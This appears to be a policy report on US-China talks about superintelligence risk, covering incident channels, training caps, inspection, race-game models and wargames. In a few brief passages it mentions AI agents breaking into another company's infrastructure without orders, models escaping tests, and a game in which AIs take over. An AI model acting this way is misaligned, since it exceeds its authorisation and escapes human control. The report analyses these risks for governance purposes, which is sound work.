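| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next exchange "by November 2026" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Military decisions | People always involved, and no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI "remains under human control", with no specific military limits |

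Both governments leave out details that matter more than the difference in names. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

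If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, Beijing could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. A call between the two governments might help, but only if someone with enough authority answered and had a reason to believe the caller.

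The military agreement is more doubtful because no written statement released after the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Xi may have agreed to it during the talks but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Even in Bessent's version, it isn't clear whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement or a commander would have to confirm each attack, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower, but it is firmer because both governments put it in writing.

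### Why Beijing is talking

Chinese officials may bargain over AI because they fear it, because they want to limit American export controls and slow American AI development, or because they want standing among developing countries. All three motives could be at work, since the Foreign Ministry, the trade negotiators and the people who write safety standards want different things.

The best evidence that China's leaders really fear losing control of AI is that the national safety framework warns Chinese developers, rather than foreigners, about it. Yuyuan Tantian's proposals also address the right problem, since governments can't jointly manage a runaway model until they agree on what counts as one. But a badly frightened government would probably have put firmer limits on its own laboratories by now, and Chinese rules still leave most internal research unregulated.

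Export controls better explain the timing and the choice of negotiators. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". That would explain Xi's unusual hospitality two days after the new chip rule. Beijing is probably less interested in buying more finished chips, because Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s that Washington would let them buy.

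There is little evidence that China is using talks to slow the Americans. If that were its main aim, Beijing had an excellent opportunity to praise Amodei's proposal and ask Washington to act. Chinese officials may have turned it down because they expected Trump to refuse anyway, or feared that China would have to slow down too.

China's desire for international standing explains the World AI Cooperation Organization and the constant references to inclusiveness. It explains the incident channel with Washington less well, because the channel does not help countries that want cheap AI, although talking to Washington as an equal does bring China some prestige.

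China's behavior when cooperation puts it at a disadvantage would help separate these motives. If it limited its own laboratories while American export controls stayed in place, that would be strong evidence of fear. Reporting an embarrassing incident, such as a Chinese model escaping from a test, before foreigners found out would be strong evidence too.

If export controls are the main concern, China should be less willing to talk when they tighten and more willing when they ease. Beijing has made this kind of link before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Shenzhen readout is slight evidence against such a link on AI, because Xi endorsed AI cooperation three days after a damaging chip rule. Confirmation that the 27 November session went ahead would be stronger evidence. Replacing trade officials with scientists and security officials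 would also suggest that China had begun to treat AI risk as a separate problem.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's budget would show what China wants from the organization. If China wants international standing, most of the money would probably go to training, data centres and cheap models for members. Spending on tests for dangerous abilities, with results that Chinese companies couldn't suppress, would suggest a different purpose.

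### What a shift in priority would change

If Xi came to believe that superintelligence was close and that China was losing the race to build it, he would want a deal that limited the Americans or secured China a share of what they built. If he thought China could catch up, he might keep the talks friendly and vague while China continued its own work.

Kyle Chan of Brookings considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him room to approve talks. If American intelligence discovered a Chinese crash programme, that confidence might disappear just as Beijing became more interested in a deal. Fear could instead make both governments more willing to negotiate, as it did for Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

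### Notification

Notification agreements would be the easiest to extend. China and Russia have had an agreement since 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and China gave the United States some warning of its missile test in September 2024. If superintelligence became a priority, Beijing would probably want notice of accidents, very large training runs, and the point at which AI began to do most of a laboratory's research.

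American companies would be reluctant to provide this information because a truthful report would reveal their progress to China. An incident report might also expose weaknesses in their security.

On the Chinese side, the difficulty would be getting bad news to the official who takes Washington's call. A laboratory might hide an AI's escape from local officials, who might then hide it from Beijing. Officials may also be unwilling to speak to Americans until their superiors have decided what to say. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That refusal did no lasting harm, but a fast-spreading AI agent might leave much less time to respond.

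Each country could check some reports for itself, because it would notice a foreign agent in its own networks. But it would probably learn of an unreported accident inside a foreign laboratory only from spies or whistleblowers.

### Limits on training

The simplest limit would cap the number of operations used to train one model. Beijing would want a low cap and Washington a high one, because a low cap would hold back American companies while leaving China room to catch up. If the governments set it at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what xAI used for Grok 4, American companies couldn't train anything larger than that 2025 model. A cap of 10²⁸ operations would allow American training runs twenty times as large as Grok 4's, and a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips of the kind described earlier would need about 13 years to reach it.

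Neither cap would work for long by itself. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of compute, so the governments would have to keep lowering the limit. A cap on single runs would also miss AI researchers running many small experiments, which is how a laboratory might pursue recursive self-improvement.

Satellites can find a large data centre and help estimate its electricity use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check, in which the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then use the record to rerun small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the saved snapshots.

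The method depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. To join, China would have to declare all its chips, including smuggled ones it doesn't admit to having. Chinese regulators already question the security of Nvidia's chips and would be unlikely to welcome American monitoring software on them. Washington would have equally good reason to distrust records produced by Huawei's chips.

### Shared access

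If China's leaders expected to lose the race to superintelligence, they might ask for access to the winner's system. The United States could let Chinese hospitals, laboratories and companies use an American superintelligence over the internet, or the two countries could build one together at a shared site. Either arrangement would address China's fear of exclusion more directly than a slowdown would, and give Beijing less reason to sabotage the American project.

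The American objection is that a Chinese user could distil the system or use it for weapons research, and that more useful access would be more dangerous. Restrictions could reduce this risk, but they would also let Washington decide which Chinese problems the system was allowed to solve.

For the Party, relying on an American system might be almost as bad as going without one. The Americans could cut off access during a crisis over Taiwan. The system might also give citizens answers that the censors forbid, or give officials subtly bad advice, and nobody in Beijing would be able to prove it. Nor could China verify that the Americans were sharing their best model rather than keeping a stronger one for themselves. A joint project would help with this, but each government would still worry that the other had a secret laboratory.

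### Mutual inspection

Inspection could make a training limit or a joint project more credible. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. China already accepts international inspections at some civilian nuclear sites and under the chemical weapons treaty, so the Party's secrecy doesn't completely rule out inspection.

Arms control would still be difficult for AI. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to expose cheating also reveal military secrets. An inspector who learned enough about a Chinese data centre to confirm what it was training might also learn where to bomb it. American companies would similarly worry about spies copying their model weights.

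Inspectors would also need to question engineers, and a Chinese engineer who mentioned an undeclared cluster could go to prison under China's state secrets law. Xi might order full cooperation, but to speak candidly, engineers would have to believe that the order would still protect them after the inspectors left.

A weaker arrangement would let each country inspect its own companies. Gilad Abiri argues in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next round of talks should deal with what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a start. The two governments could agree on tests of whether a model can hack or escape, run them at home and share the results, without giving foreigners access to the models. This would suit Beijing's desire for control and might help if both governments were sincerely worried. But either government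 could withhold its best model from testing, and tests before release would miss any system its developers never planned to release.

Stronger verification would take time to negotiate and build. The 1987 missile treaty took six years from first talks to signing, and its inspectors looked for large objects that both countries knew how to recognise.

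## Which response is likelier under which conditions

China's leaders could combine building, restraint, obstruction and bargaining in many ways. Their choice would depend mostly on how far ahead they thought the United States was, how soon they expected superintelligence, whether they trusted Washington to keep an agreement, and how much they feared losing control of the technology.

### A worked example with invented numbers

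The numbers here are invented and estimate nothing. Suppose that a decisive American advantage would cost China 100, and that it has probability p if China carries on as now. Chinese planners compare four options by their expected cost, which weights each possible loss by its probability:

- Carrying on costs 100p.
- Racing costs 70p + 10. It makes the American advantage three-tenths less likely, at a price of 5 in money and 5 in accident risk.
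- Obstruction costs 50p + 25. It halves the probability, but retaliation and the risk of war add 25.
- Bargaining costs 100p(1 − 0.6q) + 3, where q is the chance that a deal holds. A deal that holds cuts the probability by 60%, and negotiating costs 3 either way.

Racing has a lower expected loss than carrying on (70p + 10 versus 100p) when p is above 1/3, and obstruction beats racing when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 45 for racing and 53 − 30q for bargaining, so bargaining beats racing when q is above about 0.27.

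| p | Carrying on | Racing | Obstruction | Bargaining if q = 0.2 | Bargaining if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 24 | 35 | 20.6 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 47 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 73 | 70 | 82.2 | 66 |

If the leaders have little faith in a deal (q = 0.2), the option with the lowest expected loss changes from carrying on to racing and then to obstruction as p rises. If they think a deal has an even chance of holding (q = 0.5), bargaining has the lowest expected loss in every row, even at p = 1, when they are certain that the Americans will otherwise win.

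For p to be high, China's leaders must believe that the Americans are ahead and that their lead would last and be decisive. Frelinger and Mueller trace an all-out race to the expectation that whoever is first will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A Chinese leader who thought the Americans were two years ahead, but also thought China could always copy them, would still have a low p.

China will be short of good chips until at least 2028, so racing would achieve little if superintelligence were a year away. If racing made the American advantage only a tenth less likely, its expected loss would be 90p + 10, which is never lower than the expected loss from carrying on. Leaders who expected superintelligence very soon might therefore rule out racing and choose between obstruction and a deal.

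Leaders who became more afraid of losing control of their own AI might behave more aggressively towards the American programme. If the accident risk from racing adds a loss of more than 10 instead of 5, racing is never the option with the lowest loss. Without a credible deal, that option is then carrying on up to p = 0.5 and obstruction above it. These leaders would also have more to gain from a deal, especially if they feared an accident in an American laboratory as much as one at home.

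### What the example leaves out

China would probably mix its responses. It could expand its own programme while negotiating, which might give it something to trade. But if the Americans discovered a secret crash effort, they would be less likely to keep a deal. China could also restrain its own programme without a deal, which would reduce the risk of a Chinese accident but do nothing about the American lead.

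The example also assumes a single group of planners with one set of numbers. In practice, the security services, the industry ministry and the companies would each estimate p with their own budgets in mind, so Xi could choose badly even if he picked the best option according to the figures he received.

The most serious omission is the American reaction. If China raced, Washington might tighten chip controls or speed up its own work, which would remove much of the benefit of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, as one of its main objections, that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The paper adds that racing developers give up some safety for speed, so a country could end up in more danger with no better chance of winning.

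### What the race models add

A two-player model can include the other side's reaction. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gains A, and the other gains B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the shared danger.

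Accelerating alone changes a country's expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, two countries that keep to the baseline can each expect 60, while a country that accelerates alone can expect 76 − c. If c is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up with 60 − c, less than if neither had raced. If c is above 16, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable.

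Mutual racing is stable too, however large c is. A country whose rival is already racing can expect 60 − c if it joins in and 44 − c if it doesn't. Because c is subtracted in both cases, the danger has no effect on its choice. A Chinese leader convinced that the Americans were racing would therefore race as well, even if he was terrified of the result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that fear of coming second can make players race regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

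This bleak result depends on the assumption that one racer creates as much danger as two. Two crash programmes are presumably more dangerous than one, in which case China could reduce the risk by staying out. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

They also assume that the two countries are alike, but China and the United States are not. China has fewer chips, but its laboratories have done well by learning from American releases. If coming second were worth 60 to China instead of 20, the benefit of accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. American secrecy and chip controls raise that benefit by making second place worse, but they also make a Chinese race less likely to succeed. It is hard to say which effect would matter more to Beijing.

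Another version of the model has many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Until then, countries collect ordinary returns from their AI. Suppose c is 10 in the example above and each country sticks to one pace. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 6 more. Slow progress therefore makes cooperation easier. China's present strategy is designed to earn ordinary returns, and according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, it is also meant to avoid a bubble. Leaders who thought superintelligence was decades away would have little reason to give up those benefits.

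*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors sacrifice once a race has begun. Each team has some skill at building AI and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 if the team is indifferent to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

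In the case of two teams whose skill also varies between 0 and 1, their equations give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always helps. More teams usually make things worse. With five teams that have maximum enmity and don't know any team's skill, including their own, the first figure rises from 50% to 80%. Knowing how skilled the teams are makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

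Abraham and colleagues want China and the United States to verify each other's restraint. Each country could do this without learning how good the other's models are, which is the knowledge that makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 paper. But an inspector at a Chinese data centre might easily learn how good China's models are while checking its compliance, so an agreement would need methods that reveal as little as possible about performance.

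*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in its model and finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

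*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it doubts the other will hold back. It argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to cause war or loss of control. It also warns that a race would damage liberal democracy, but that wouldn't worry the Party. War and loss of control should, but only if its leaders think about accidents as carefully as they do about American power.

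*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for being first is large, this works only if the gap between them is moderate, because a country close behind would rather try to win and a leader far ahead has little reason to share. A lag of six to eight months could count as small or large, depending on how fast AI was improving.

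These models help identify which beliefs matter, but none can predict what Beijing would do, because nobody knows the payoffs its leaders have in mind. The most important belief seems to be whether the United States would stop if China did.

### How the choice changes as AGI gets closer

China's most likely response differs in each of the four phases that CNAS describes. The responses suggested here are inferences from China's interests and resources.

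*Both countries are pursuing AGI.* If superintelligence became a priority at this stage, China would have time to build chip factories and little reason to risk a war. It would probably build more and keep talking, with espionage and supply restrictions playing a smaller part. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long and ambiguous period before AGI is dangerous because governments may miscalculate, so faster development could bring stability. Miles Brundage replies in effect that haste is the problem, since developers who cut corners could cause accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Brundage's worry is more relevant to China, because developers short of chips would be tempted to use less compute for safety tests.

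If the United States were close to AGI, China would have little time to catch up. Its leaders would urgently want a deal, and would be most tempted by sabotage if they didn't trust one. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes an attack less likely but also delays any serious offer. If China were close to AGI, its leaders would probably want secrecy and speed, and would be much less interested in a cap on training.

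If only the United States had AGI, it would be too late for China to prevent this through sabotage. China would do better to copy the American system, seek access to it, and protect its own networks and nuclear forces. It might have some time to do this, because the United States would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power. If only China had AGI, it would probably guard the system closely and offer its benefits to friendly countries.

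*Both countries have AGI.* They might find it easier to agree on how to prevent accidents, since neither could still hope to reach AGI first. But they could begin a new race to superintelligence, with AI doing much of the research. A deal at this stage would have to cover the move from AGI to superintelligence, which is the most dangerous step, and there might be very little time to negotiate it.

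CNAS also describes five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, and Chinese leaders might fear some of them much more than others.

Faster economic growth is the route closest to current policy. Leaders who worried about it would put AI into more factories and try to keep up in research. It is uncertain whether an early lead would last, and RAND asks when one would bring durable economic dominance and when only temporary gains. If the gains were temporary, China could follow without falling permanently behind.

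Influence over the world's information would probably frighten the Party more than new military capabilities would. But the Party could respond to that influence by blocking foreign models, tightening censorship and exporting Chinese models, none of which requires superintelligence. New military capabilities would be a stronger reason to race, protect the nuclear force or sabotage American projects.

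Loss of control could harm China no matter who built the system. It is therefore the best reason for a deal, and the only one of the five routes that gives China a direct interest in the safety of American laboratories. The last route, which CNAS calls "downstream political effects", could include unrest in China over lost jobs. That would give China's leaders a reason to slow the use of AI, but not AI research.

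### Exercises in which people play China

Exercises can include things that equations leave out, such as bluffing, confusion and bad decisions. The best known is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the development of very powerful AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play the roles of technology companies and governments such as China and the United States.

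The game's developers reported in 2024 that players representing companies generally ended up racing, and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is some evidence that people find obstruction tempting, although attacking is much easier in a game.

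TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris, set in 2026, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. When Washington tightened its real chip controls that November, less drastically, Beijing threatened countermeasures and Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump. The moderator's ruling reflects what the simulation's designers think about Taiwan, so it isn't independent evidence of how China would react.

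Individual players can also make a big difference. In one informal session with five players, one person played China and another played Tencent. The China player already knew the game well and began with secret moves backed by large resources. A newcomer might have played a much more open China.

An exercise by AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, comes closest to this report's question. In a version called "Optimal China", China's government was competent, feared that AI could destroy humanity, and would not accept American dominance. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and China had little leverage to push for a treaty pausing AI. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres, and the AIs eventually took over.

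In an earlier game, a similarly alarmed American government had proposed the deal, and the countries paused AI and kept control. China made a counterproposal in that game but couldn't win support for it even from economic partners like Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. One participant attributed the difference to bargaining power, because the United States could offer China a share in a future it would otherwise lose, while China had nothing to offer a leader who didn't fear AI. Another thought China should have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier.

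Two games are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. In the worked example, China can't choose q alone, because a deal depends on what Washington fears. Chinese leaders who want a deal should therefore seek it while they still have something to trade, such as rare earths, restraint in their own research or access to their market.

RAND has run a related exercise, Two Moonshots, six times. In its scenario, American intelligence reports that the Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and players advise the president. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up American work, while those who worried more about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Nobody plays China, so the exercise is evidence only about how the United States might respond.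 It suggests that the American response to a Chinese crash programme would depend heavily on who was advising the president.

Most people who play China in these games appear to be Western researchers and former officials. They know American debates about AI well, and many already take superintelligence seriously, whereas real Chinese leaders would first have to be convinced. They don't depend on classified reports written by nervous subordinates, and they can't lose their careers or their freedom for contradicting Xi. A small team can also change China's policy quickly in the game, without having to persuade a ministry or a province. Former Chinese officials would know more about these pressures, though they might not feel free to play candidly.

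The games are therefore more useful for finding problems that any Chinese government would face, such as a lack of chips or bargaining power, than for predicting what Xi would do about them.

### Signs that the priority has shifted

CNAS recommends that the American government track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. The most useful signs that Beijing has changed its mind are those that would require China to give up something it now values, though all of them could have other causes.

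| Sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Most new Huawei chips go to one or two sites, and other companies complain of shortages | A campaign against idle data centres |
| Beijing drops its limits on Nvidia chips and lets companies buy all they can | Trouble making Huawei chips, or a trade concession |
| Ministries take money or chips from AI Plus to pay for frontier research | A tight budget |
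| Top researchers from rival companies stop publishing and move to the same place | Fear of leaks and poaching |
| Several laboratories stop releasing open-weight models at once | Worries about hacking, or a need for revenue |
| The Party creates a body for AGI under a Standing Committee member, with a deadline | Rivalry between ministries |
| Regulators require companies to report large internal training runs | Concern about cyberattacks |
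| Diplomats propose a limit on training that would bind China too | An attempt to slow the Americans |

The chip and budget signs point mainly to building, while a reporting rule or a training limit would suggest that leaders also fear the technology. Another mention of AGI in a plan would be weak evidence, because officials can add a phrase without giving anything up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the shift has happened. A sign, perhaps the concentration of chips, appears in 60% of cases if it has happened and in 10% if it hasn't. In 1,000 such cases, the shift has happened in 100, and 60 of these show the sign. It hasn't happened in the other 900, and 90 of these also show the sign. The shift has therefore happened in 60 of the 150 cases that show the sign, so an observer who sees it should raise their estimate from 10% to 40%.

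If an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a shift has happened, a sign six times as likely after a shift as without one raises the estimate to only 40%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. If researchers stop travelling and stop publishing in the same month, one secrecy order may explain both, and the observer should count them as little more than one sign.

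Secrecy also makes not seeing the sign weaker evidence against a shift. With the original numbers, not seeing it would lower the estimated probability of a shift from 10% to about 5%. If China hid its programme so well that the sign appeared after only 15% of shifts, the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%.
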